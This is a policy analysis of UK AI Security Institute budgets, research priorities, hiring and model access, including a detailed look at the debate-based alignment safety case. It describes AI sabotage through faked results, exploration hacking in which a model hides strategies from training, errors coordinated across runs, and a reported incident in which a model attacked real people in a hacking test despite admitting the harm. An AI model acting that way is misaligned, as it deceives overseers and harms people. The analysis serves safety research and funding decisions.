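The government has since promised the institute an additional £120 million, without specifying the years, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. If the institute spent it evenly over the last three years of DSIT's plan, its annual budget would rise to £100 million. The same announcement included larger sums for biosecurity and cyber defence. The Budget followed four days later. Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) reported two further items in it, a unit to deal with rogue AI agents and money for cyber security in public services.

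| Budget line | £ million | What it pays for | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2025/26 | 66 | Testing and research together | DSIT |
| UK institute, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | 240 | Testing and research together | DSIT |
| UK institute, October 2026 addition | 120 | Testing, research and technical standards | HM Treasury |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | £100 million for a laboratory; £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures | HM Treasury |
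| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | 70 | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy | HM Treasury |
| National Cyber Shield | 60 | AI for cyber defence, including a £25 million challenge fund | HM Treasury |
| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | Detecting and responding to AI systems outside their intended controls | Koopman |
| Cyber security in public services | 24 | Hospitals, schools and local authorities | Koopman |

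The table covers only Britain because comparable official figures for other institutes are scarce. The British figures don't separate foundational research from testing. The clearest figure for foundational research is the £27 million in The Alignment Project, and some of that comes from outside donors. DSIT also plans to give £1.22 billion over four years to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a separate public research funder, but its plan doesn't show how much of this is for AI safety.

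At the end of November, the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had put "another £500 million" into testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of public services, on top of £200 million at the last Spending Review. The office didn't itemise either figure. The October items in the table add up to £479 million, so most of the £500 million is probably the same money.

The October package also shows that a government could easily meet a one-third target by defining safety broadly. Bengio and colleagues' list of safety problems includes tools to defend against cyberattacks and biological risks. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), security programmes received £415 million of the £621 million announced on 24 October. Under a broad definition, two thirds of the package counts as safety spending, although less than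 a fifth went to the institute.

All of this is far below what Jones's conclusion would require. Britain's GDP is roughly £3 trillion, so 1 percent would be about £30 billion a year, twice DSIT's entire research budget. In HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026), the Chancellor met one of the government's two main fiscal rules with only £15 billion to spare in 2029–30.

The UK institute's planned spending is also small compared with what companies spend. Bengio and colleagues describe frontier models trained on billion-dollar supercomputers, and $1 billion would fund the institute at its planned rate for about 12 years. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in computing power, model credits and other help, though the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Their cash gifts are much smaller. OpenAI's $7.5 million for The Alignment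 Project would cover about five weeks of the institute's planned spending.

The government is putting more money into the AI industry than into the institute. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI capabilities (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That is more than four times the £360 million planned for the institute, although the two sums may cover different periods.

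### Testing now or research for later

Testing and foundational research compete for the institute's money. Tests can give a minister something to act on within weeks, and without them a government might not know that a dangerous model was close. Research can take years and may fail. Suppose a research project has an even chance of finishing before dangerous models arrive, and its results would be useless if it finished later. To be worth funding instead of testing, the project would have to promise at least twice the benefit for the same money.

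Some research could well meet that condition, because testing alone can't fix the problems it reveals. If tests show that a model is dangerous and nobody knows how to make it safe, the government is left with bad options, such as trying to keep the model off the market. It also can't wait for alarming test results before funding research, because the findings would come too late.

The UK institute currently faces pressure to focus on testing. The Treasury's description of the £120 million is mostly about testing and technical standards. The Prime Minister's Office has also given the institute new work: publishing details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, helping companies with independent evaluations of their models, and making its expertise available to other countries. If the same senior staff have to do all this, foundational research could shrink even as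 the budget grows. Giving foundational research its own budget line would at least make any such decline visible.

### Safety research or cyber defence

A quarter of the £479 million in October items is for the institute, and nearly a third is for the three cyber security programmes. This is in addition to the £210 million Government Cyber Action Plan described in DSIT's annual report (2026).

Cyber defence is attractive to a finance minister because most of the benefit stays in the country that pays for it, whereas a safety method helps everyone. Cyber defence also protects against attackers who use a model that no safety researcher has worked on. The threat already exists. In November the Prime Minister said that the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, though investigations were continuing.

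But cyber defence increasingly depends on safety research. Bengio and colleagues argue that AI systems will eventually be able to get around defences built by people, and that stronger defences run by AI will require knowing how to make AI safe and aligned. The National Cyber Shield will use AI agents with access to government networks, which will be at risk if the agents are unreliable.

Hospitals, banks and power companies lose money when hackers get in, so they have their own reasons to pay for cyber defence. Hardly anyone has a comparable reason to pay for foundational research, such as a proof about AI debate. An extra £10 million of public money therefore probably makes more difference to foundational research, even if cyber defence should receive more in total.

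### The shortage of researchers

A large budget is only useful if there are enough people to spend it on. A third of the £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan would be about £167 million a year. If a researcher costs £250,000 a year, including computing power and support staff, that would pay for about 670 researchers. McAleese estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety worldwide in 2025. At the same cost per researcher, one percent of Britain's GDP would pay for 120,000.

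The shortage of senior researchers is harder to fix because they also train the junior ones. If a country has 20 senior researchers who can each supervise four people, and a junior researcher needs five years to become senior, the country can train only 80 people in the first five years, however much it spends.

A government that sets its budget without considering the supply of safety researchers will mostly bid for people who already do this work. Salaries will rise, and some researchers will move from a company or university to the institute. That may be worthwhile if they can then work on neglected problems or publish what a company would keep secret. Otherwise the public money has low additionality, meaning it produces little research that would not have happened anyway.

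Governments can also spend money in ways that depend less on this small group, such as buying computing power or recruiting from other fields, including complexity theory and cognitive science. Bengio and colleagues also suggest prizes and advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it. With these, a government pays only for success, but it still needs people who can do the work.

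The shortage of researchers also helps to answer how much to spend, which cost-benefit models leave open. The first few million pounds may do a lot of good because they pay for capable people who would otherwise work on something else. Once those people are all busy, further money does much less until more are trained. So it seems sensible to fund all the good researchers who are available, pay to train more, and increase the budget as they arrive. Jones's model doesn't include this limit, and fewer than 2 percent of his simulations gave an answer between zero and 1 percent of GDP, the range that contains all of Britain's planned spending on the institute.

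### Could more safety research speed up AI?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a larger budget could lead to dangerous models sooner. Research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, also made chatbots easier to sell.

Whether such a project does more harm than good depends on how much it speeds up safety methods compared with dangerous models. If it brings a safety method forward by a year and dangerous models forward by two months, researchers gain ten months. Jones cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggesting that faster growth could even be desirable. They describe a "time of perils" in which a society is advanced enough to face high risks but not yet rich enough to spend enough on reducing them, so getting through it quickly may be best. Faster growth helps little, though, if the extra wealth doesn't go into safety or if safety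 research needs time more than money.

Safety's small share of AI research also matters. If that share is 2 percent, as the Emerging Technology Observatory estimated, a project that contributed equally to safety and to capabilities would add 49 times as much to safety research as to the rest of the field, relative to the size of each. That is reassuring about a typical project, but less so about a rare one that changes what companies can sell.

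Companies would probably pay for product-like research anyway, so public funders can reduce the risk of replacing private spending by leaving that research to them. The risk is therefore a better reason to choose projects carefully than to spend less overall.

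## Choosing which research problems to work on

A safety budget does the most good when it funds work on important problems that nobody else would have worked on. Researchers won't necessarily choose those problems. The AI Security Institute's alignment team argues that people tend to choose problems with attractive theory or easy experiments, and neglect others that matter just as much for a system's safety.

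The UK institute decides which risks to study by starting from possible harms. For alignment research, it starts from a technique that might work and looks for what is missing. Another approach is to ask experts to rank the options, as researchers led by a think tank did in 2025.

### Three tests for a research area

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, gives three main tests for choosing which risks to work on. They are whether the risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government-backed organisation is best placed to deliver the solutions.

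The institute chose six areas of risk: hacking, other crime, dual-use science (research that can lead to both medicines and weapons), autonomous systems that escape human control, AI's influence on people's beliefs and behaviour, and the effects on society as AI spreads. Two more teams work on better ways to test models in any area.

Crime shows how the tests narrow an area down. Fraud does a lot of harm, but fraudsters managed without AI and can find advice online, so the institute looks for crimes in which a frontier model helps significantly more than the internet or the dark web would. It plans to give people long tasks and compare those who have a model with those who only have internet search. It does this work with the Home Office and law enforcement, which would probably share less with a university. Dual-use science suits a government body even better because so much of it has to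 stay secret, and the agenda leaves out the details.

Other areas fit less well. The work on society, which the institute began in 2025, covers overreliance on AI and changes in the labour market. Both could happen with models well behind the frontier if enough people used them. Biased decisions and privacy violations can also do widespread harm, but neither has an area of its own. The agenda gives no scores or weights and doesn't list the areas the institute rejected, so it is hard to tell whether someone else applying the same tests would choose the same six.

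The institute keeps its research on solutions separate from its research on individual risks, with one team each for safeguards against misuse, control and alignment. This makes sense because most solutions address more than one risk. For example, safeguards that are hard to get around would stop both someone planning a cyberattack and someone planning a poisoning. Alignment has its own team because control may fail on much more capable models.

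### From a technique to a list of problems

The alignment team starts with a proposed technique, such as debate, and writes a safety case sketch for it. The sketch divides the main claim, that the system is safe in a particular setting, into smaller claims, then divides those until each rests on evidence such as a proof or an experiment.

The team marks a gap where the evidence doesn't exist. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) shows some of these gaps as empty boxes in a diagram. The team then restates each gap as a problem in an established field, such as complexity theory, and looks for specialists in that field who don't yet work on alignment. It pays for some of their work through grants.

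This approach suits a field short of people, because newcomers can work on most of the problems without waiting for progress on the others. The team thinks existing problems alone could occupy ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" from engineers without the practice behind it. Engineers in safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after developing it. This criticism doesn't quite fit the debate sketch, which describes a system that doesn't exist yet and is mainly meant to guide research. But the method does work backwards from a conclusion researchers hope to reach, so a hazard that nobody has thought of won't show up as a gap. Buhl and colleagues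 describe one of their own assumptions, about what is most likely to go wrong in training, as "mostly a hunch".

### What a developer would have to show about debate

The sketch is about an AI agent that does AI research inside an AI company. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing work that would take a human a week or two. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

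The company trains the agent through debate, in which one AI system proposes an answer, another attacks it, and a model that imitates human judges picks the winner. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI coder that has written a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic disputes a single step, which relies on a library of ready-made code. The coder cites the library's documentation, but the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge can then check which version is running without having to understand the whole program.

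Each debate follows one path through a very large tree of possible arguments. Buhl and colleagues compare this to a game of Go, which shows who the stronger player is even though it follows only one sequence of moves.

A developer who wanted to rely on this training would have to defend four claims.

**Training has taught the systems to play well.** Formally, they should be close to an equilibrium, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. The main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it wants to hide from people. One possible check is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score barely drops, it probably wasn't holding back. But Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to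 reliably rule out exploration hacking, and they call this a major gap.

**Good play leads to correct answers.** Debate is meant to train systems on questions too hard for people to judge, so the developer can't simply check the answers. The sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that follows every branch of the argument and asks a judge about each. The developer has to show that debate gives the same results as this process, and that the process is nearly always right. The process could go wrong if judges share a bias, or if the truth is hard to argue for. For example, an experienced researcher may know that an experiment is a bad idea without being able to prove it.

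**The agent's behaviour stays similar in use.** The company would keep holding debates about the agent's work and retraining it on the results, so that the agent is still rewarded for honesty.

**A few mistakes can't do serious harm.** Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes five bad actions. If bad actions occur at random, about one run in 270 will contain at least five, which is more than one run a year at one run a day. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, about one run in nine million will contain enough. The company can therefore become much safer by making sabotage take more bad actions, for example by holding several debates about the final paper and rejecting it if it fails any of them.

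However, a model that chooses its errors could make none in nine runs and ten in the next, and still average one per run. The resets should make such planning harder, but Buhl and colleagues accept that the argument fails if the model can coordinate across runs. The argument also doesn't cover uses in which a single error could be catastrophic.

The gaps in these claims lead to problems in several fields:

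| What could go wrong | Problem for specialists | Field |
|---|---|---|
| A debater holds back during training | Show that it has no high-scoring strategies left to try | Learning theory, interpretability |
| A dishonest debater hides a flaw that nobody can find | Write rules that let an honest debater win with a similar amount of computation | Complexity theory |
| Judges are wrong on some unknown set of questions | Detect when those mistakes could change the answer | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
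| The system behaves badly only in rare situations | Find the situations that trigger bad behaviour | Interpretability, learning theory |
| The system picks valid answers that serve a hidden aim | Make its choice among valid answers suitably random | Reinforcement learning |

### The obfuscated arguments problem

Theorists have made the most visible progress on the problem in the second row of the table. In the original version of debate, a critic has to point to the false step in an argument. Suppose a dishonest debater answers an easy question with an argument of 100 steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The honest critic knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to guess where the flaw is, so training would reward the critic one time in 100 and the dishonest debater the other 99. Such arguments came up in earlier debate experiments without anyone trying to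 produce them.

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, is well suited to this problem. Researchers can use it to ask whether some set of rules lets an honest player win without doing far more computation than a dishonest one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the critic has to do. One debater, the prover, still breaks its argument into steps. The other, the estimator, now gives the probability that each step is true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a step and claim that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

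In the example with 100 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99 percent chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only about 37 percent, so the argument already looks weak. To defend it, the prover has to find a probability that the estimator got wrong. But the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, and whichever step it picks will be true 99 times in 100, as the estimator said.

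However, an honest prover can lose in the same way. If all 100 steps are true, the estimator's probabilities are each off by only one percentage point. Each error may be too small for the prover to exploit, but together they make a correct argument fail. The method therefore needs arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. The argument for a program that passes many overlapping tests is stable because one doubtful test hardly matters, but an argument that depends on every step in a long chain is not stable.

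Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win. They also prove that an honest estimator with comparable computation wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The method rejects unstable arguments, which is safe but not useful. Nobody knows how many of the important questions in AI research have stable arguments. The new rules also fail to catch a debater who uses a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, which some older versions of debate do catch.

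An earlier version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability in terms of the wrong kind of probability. Three of its authors, at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the mistake, according to the July 2026 version. This supports bringing in specialists, but it is also a reason not to rest a safety case on a proof that few people have checked.

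### What an asymptotic guarantee promises

The alignment team hopes for an asymptotic guarantee, a proof of where a process ends up if it goes on for long enough. For example, the share of heads is certain to approach a half as someone keeps tossing a fair coin. But this result is little help in predicting the first three tosses, and it doesn't apply to a coin that isn't fair.

For debate, the proof would guarantee that nearly all of the system's answers are correct if training continues until neither debater can improve much. Real training might stop before that point, or seem to have reached it when a model is holding back. So the proof is only useful together with evidence that training has reached that point, and some of that evidence has to come from experiments.

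The team presents this as a compromise. Tests of current models may provide too little evidence about future ones, while a complete mathematical proof that a particular AI system meets its specification may be too hard to produce.

### What experts would fund

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to rank research priorities across the whole field. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, led the work. Earlier overviews, including the internationally drafted Singapore Consensus, described the field without ranking its parts.

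The survey by O'Brien and colleagues divided technical research on AI safety and security into 105 areas. Of the 515 researchers invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, and they rated only the areas they knew. They rated each area's importance from 1 to 5 by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing over $10 billion of economic damage. They rated its tractability on the same scale, by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Each area's score, out of 25, was its average importance multiplied by its average tractability. The scores exclude 29 areas that had too few ratings.

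| Rank of 76 | Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
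| 4 | Automated tools for supervising AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 32 | Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 |
| 76 | Mathematics of how training finds good solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Practical work on evaluation and monitoring did best, and the theory of how neural networks learn did worst. This supports the UK institute's testing work more than its choice of debate as a research problem.

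The exact order means little because so few people rated each area. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and it would have dropped to sixth if one of them had given it a 3 instead of a 5. Debate's score is a bit more reliable because ten people rated it.

The question about $10 million over two years also puts slow research at a disadvantage. The amount is about £3.7 million a year, or roughly 6 percent of the UK institute's planned annual budget, and the institute can fund a problem for longer. Several areas scored high on importance but low on tractability, notably access control (4.75 and 2.75). Most were in security engineering, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes of two to five years for these. The time limit doesn't explain debate's middling rank, though, because debate would still come only 27th if the ranking used importance alone. Debate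 did rank above amplification (47th) and recursive reward modelling (63rd), two other proposals for using AI to help people supervise AI.

The survey didn't ask who else would do the work, which is a bigger problem for a public funder. AI companies, METR and several governments already test models for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues think this testing still gets too little money, and they may be right, but even in an important and tractable area, public money can mostly replace private money. The UK institute deals with this better by asking whether a government-backed body is best placed to do the work. The survey also can't show whether the institute was right to have no separate area for bias or privacy, because every area under fairness and privacy got too few ratings to rank.

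### Theory or experiment

Experiments on debate have had mixed results so far. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, such as a text that only they can read. Experiments haven't yet shown that benefit when the debaters know little or nothing more than the judge. This matters because a very capable AI system may have the same information as its judge but reason better. Most of the experiments also used one dataset of reading questions and had few rounds of debate.

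Better experiments are possible, but it is hard to test supervision of AI systems that are more capable than people. In one method, called sandwiching, researchers give a non-expert an AI assistant and test whether the pair can match an expert's answers. The alignment team warns that AI may be unusually easy to make safe on tasks that experts can check. This is the best argument for theory, since a proof can cover systems that nobody has built.

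On the other hand, experiments can turn up problems that theorists weren't looking for. In July 2026, during one of the UK institute's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. The model often convinced itself, for bad reasons, that its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

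This is relevant to the alignment team's decision to work on honesty first. The team reasons that people could prevent many kinds of harm by asking an honest system whether a proposed action might be harmful. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer when asked but attacked anyway. Honest answers would still be valuable, but only if somebody asks before the system acts and can stop it. The team says that honesty is probably necessary for safety but not sufficient.

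Public money is probably more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen when it pays for theory, but experiments can show which proofs are worth having. The institute lists as open questions whether obfuscated arguments arise in AI debates as theory predicts, and whether instability is a problem in practice. If a few months of experiments showed that most useful arguments were unstable, theorists would know to work first on relaxing the requirement that arguments be stable. It seems sensible to run such cheap experiments early, even in a programme mainly about theory.

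### Near-term or long-term risks

Most of the UK institute's six areas concern harm that people could do with today's models or the next ones. Alignment research is longer-term because it concerns systems more capable than any that exist.

The debate sketch, from May 2025, imagines an agent that does research tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days, or 40 to 120 working hours. METR's figures from November 2026 put the longest time horizon of public models at 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach 40 hours in about two months and 120 hours in about eight. The comparison favors the models, because METR's tasks have checkable answers and a time horizon is the length of task that a model completes only half the time. Even so, research that looked long-term when the institute planned it may be about systems that companies will have in 2027.

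AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) says that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks are now emerging while companies develop their models.

Short timelines make alignment research more urgent but also less likely to finish in time. If a proof would take five years and dangerous systems are one year away, the money would do more good in control research or monitoring. But nobody knows how far away those systems are, and a funder that always chose the faster project would never have a lasting solution. Funders can limit this risk by favouring long-term problems with useful intermediate results. A method for finding the situations that make a model misbehave, for example, would help testers immediately, even if it never became part of a full safety case.

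### One favoured technique or many

The UK institute chose to begin with debate, although it expects to broaden its work as other promising approaches appear. Concentrating on one technique carries the risk that debate won't work, but it has let the institute work out in detail what is missing, which would be hard for a small team to do for ten techniques.

One reader of the alignment team's published agenda commented that they didn't expect debate to "pan out", but were glad that the exercise still led to problems "that would be broadly useful". Someone could have drawn up a similar list of problems by asking how to make training from human feedback work. The commenter also questioned whether the problem of systematic human error was small enough to formalise, since almost any human error looks systematic if you study it in enough detail.

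In reply, a member of the team agreed that it was important for some of the ideas to be independent of debate. While writing the sketch, the team member had come to think that exploration hacking might be a larger part of the alignment problem than expected, and found this encouraging because exploration hacking might be solvable. To deal with human error, the team planned to assume only that judges are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions, and to look for rules under which the system reports uncertainty if errors on that share could change the answer. The team member conceded that this is still a big assumption about people.

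The reply is fairly convincing for the problems in the table above, most of which would matter for other techniques too, but less so for the theorems on provers and estimators, which would lose much of their value if debate failed.

Backing more techniques would also help less than it might seem, because the techniques share some gaps. The AI Security Institute thinks alignment methods must together solve three problems: rewarding the right behaviour on tasks too hard for people to judge, keeping the remaining errors from adding up to something harmful, and getting models to explore and perform at their best in training.

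Suppose five techniques each have a one in five chance of working, independently of one another. Backing all five gives a 67 percent chance that at least one works. But if all five also need a solution to exploration hacking, and the chance of finding one is only 30 percent, the overall chance drops to 20 percent. Adding a sixth technique would raise it by two percentage points, while increasing the chance of solving exploration hacking from 30 to 40 percent would raise it by nearly seven. On these made-up but not unreasonable numbers, an institute that is unsure about debate should put more money into the problems debate shares with the other techniques before funding those techniques.

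## Securing researchers, access to models and computing power

Once a government has chosen its research problems, it needs people who can solve them. Some problems also require models that only a few companies have, or more computing power than most universities can afford. The UK institute has hired over 100 technical staff but struggles to attract senior researchers, and in mid-2026 the leaders of its alignment team left to start a non-profit. Its access to new models depends on the goodwill of companies and, as it learned in September 2026, of the White House.

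### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. This makes it harder for officials to hire their friends, but it takes time. Leading AI researchers expect to start work about a week after they apply. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how the UK institute overcame this problem.

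The Commission regulates civil service hiring, and the law lets it make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. The institute's department argued that the team had to start quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills. The Commission then tried "class approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people to agreed types of role if they pass technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reports regularly on these appointments to the Commission, which publishes the senior ones. The Commission was satisfied enough to raise the department's allowance and offer the same arrangement to other organisations.

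The drawback is that exceptions are for fixed periods. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists the institute's head of testing, approved for 24 months, and its head of alignment. If 100 people were all on two-year terms and nobody stayed on, the institute would have to hire 50 people a year to stay the same size. Actual turnover should be lower, since some will presumably win permanent posts. But two years is a short time for foundational research, though long enough for many rounds of testing.

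The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. Some roles need security vetting, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, or ten for the highest clearance. Foundational research may be easier to staff from overseas, because a mathematician who works on published theory probably needs less clearance than a biologist who tests whether models can help people make weapons.

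### Pay

The institute pays technical staff a civil service salary plus a "technical talent allowance". Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, a job advert, gives the amounts:

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £35,720 | £29,280 to £39,280 | £65,000 to £75,000 |
| 4 | £42,495 | £42,505 to £52,505 | £85,000 to £95,000 |
| 5 | £55,805 | £49,195 to £59,195 | £105,000 to £115,000 |
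| 6 | £68,770 | £56,230 to £66,230 | £125,000 to £135,000 |
| 7 | £68,770 | £76,230 | £145,000 |

At the top level, more than half of the pay is allowance. This lets the institute pay researchers well without raising salaries across the civil service.

The pay is good by public-sector standards. In August 2026, The Alan Turing Institute (2026), Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a post in its defence and security programme at £45,505 to £51,241. The lowest total in the table is at least a quarter higher than that. The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* reported a range of £85,000 to £135,000 for the UK institute's first job adverts in 2023, when the average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. The top rate has since risen by only 7 percent, which is probably less than inflation.

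AI companies pay far more than the institute does. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty". If such a package is worth $2 million over four years, matching it for 100 people would cost about £37 million a year, more than 60 percent of the institute's planned budget. Paying all 100 the institute's top rate would cost £14.5 million a year.

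The institute can't compete on pay, so it has to offer something else. When Irving was deciding whether to join in 2024, he asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was a better choice than a company. He reasoned that every kind of safety work was short of people, but that technical work close to policy had the greatest shortage, especially of senior researchers.

That shortage has continued. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Irving said the AI Security Institute finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers. One likely reason is that senior people have more pay to give up. The institute's leaders also seem worried about keeping staff. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, an advert for a £44,620 job working on the problem, calls pay and retention "top priorities" for the institute's director and chief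 technical officer.

### Access to models

The UK institute tests many frontier models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but point out that the institute has no legal power to demand a model. According to The Star, the institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their best models.

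Limited access to models restricts alignment research more than testing. To find out whether a model can help with hacking, researchers mostly need to give it tasks. To find out whether a debater is holding back, Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing it and continuing to train its opponent. Researchers may need to do this, but they can't if they can only send the model questions. Looking for hidden aims inside a model requires its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving accepts that research needing full access to a frontier model's internals, or training at full scale, goes most smoothly inside a company.

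Open-weight models are a partial substitute. Researchers can retrain them and study their internals without anyone's permission. The best of them are only months behind closed models on hacking tasks. But closed models may behave differently because each company has its own training methods.

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had reviewed them. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), says the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter explanation: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according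 to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that companies could again give Britain early access. The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, which is short compared with most research projects but could easily cover the whole period in which a company lets outsiders test a model before release. The institute had spread its risk across several companies, but this didn't help because one government could stop them all at once.

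### The American comparison

The US centre has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its government has a lot of influence over the companies, but the centre has struggled to keep its leaders.

Under its first director, the centre's predecessor reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. She left in February 2025, a year after her appointment, and Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) noted that her departure made the body's direction under President Trump uncertain. In 2026 another head resigned after three months. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reports that a June executive order asks companies to hand over new models 30 days before release, and casts doubt on whether the government can check models as fast as companies produce them.

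That is still a request, but American companies have strong reasons to comply. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain can't put that kind of pressure on a company in California, but it can offer a team good enough that companies want its help. If it loses senior researchers, it may eventually lose access to models as well.

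### Computing power

The computing power an institute needs depends on its research. A complexity theorist working on debate needs very little. Experiments on small or medium-sized models need a modest cluster of GPUs, while training a frontier model costs more than the UK institute's whole budget.

The AI Security Institute tells applicants that it has "substantial" computing resources, without giving figures. In 2023 the government also promised it priority access to a public computing network that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol, Britain's largest public supercomputer for AI, with 5,448 GPUs. Even 5 percent of that machine would be about 270 GPUs, nearly 70 times as many as a typical academic AI researcher could use, according to the 2024 survey mentioned earlier.

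Public computing hardware and company credits suit different kinds of research. On its own hardware, an institute can examine the internals of an open-weight model, retrain it to misbehave and keep the whole experiment private. Credits give it access to the company's closed models, which are usually better, but only for uses the company permits. Unless the agreement prevents it, the company may also be able to see the researchers' queries. In research on safeguards, this could reveal planned attacks to the company whose defences are being tested.

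### The alignment team's leaders leave

In mid-2026, Irving left the UK institute together with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of its alignment team. Pfau was a main author of the safety case sketch for debate. They joined the leaders of Timaeus, a non-profit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, to found the non-profit Sequent, since renamed Resolution. More researchers from both teams joined them. Resolution has its main office in Berkeley, with some staff working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere, and plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years.

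Irving gave family reasons for leaving. He told 80,000 Hours that it was better for his partner to be back in the United States, and that London and the San Francisco Bay Area are the two places where he can do his work. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls the institute his favourite job so far and says he will stay on as an adviser.

He also still thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should move into government. Companies already employ so many that one more adds relatively little, whereas a government team has direct contact with policymakers and national security agencies. Other governments also listen to it. Irving recalls that these governments paid more attention to findings from independent testers such as METR when the institute presented them alongside its own.

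Irving left for family reasons, so his departure should not be taken as a judgement on government research, but those reasons don't explain why several colleagues joined the same organisation. His views on where research should happen had also changed. When he left DeepMind, he thought that most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside companies, which he now calls "a bad take". He now thinks that companies' safety teams work on a fairly narrow range of strategies, and that independent groups might find ones that work. This is an argument against working at a company, but not against staying at the UK institute, whose research he says is sometimes good simply because it is independent.

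Resolution could offer more money and more people working on theory than the institute could. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Of the $160 million, $108 million is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. The full grant is worth about £119 million, almost exactly what the Treasury added to the UK institute's budget in October and equal to nearly two years of the institute's planned spending. Resolution will use the grant only for alignment research, apart from a small budget for grants to others. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation.

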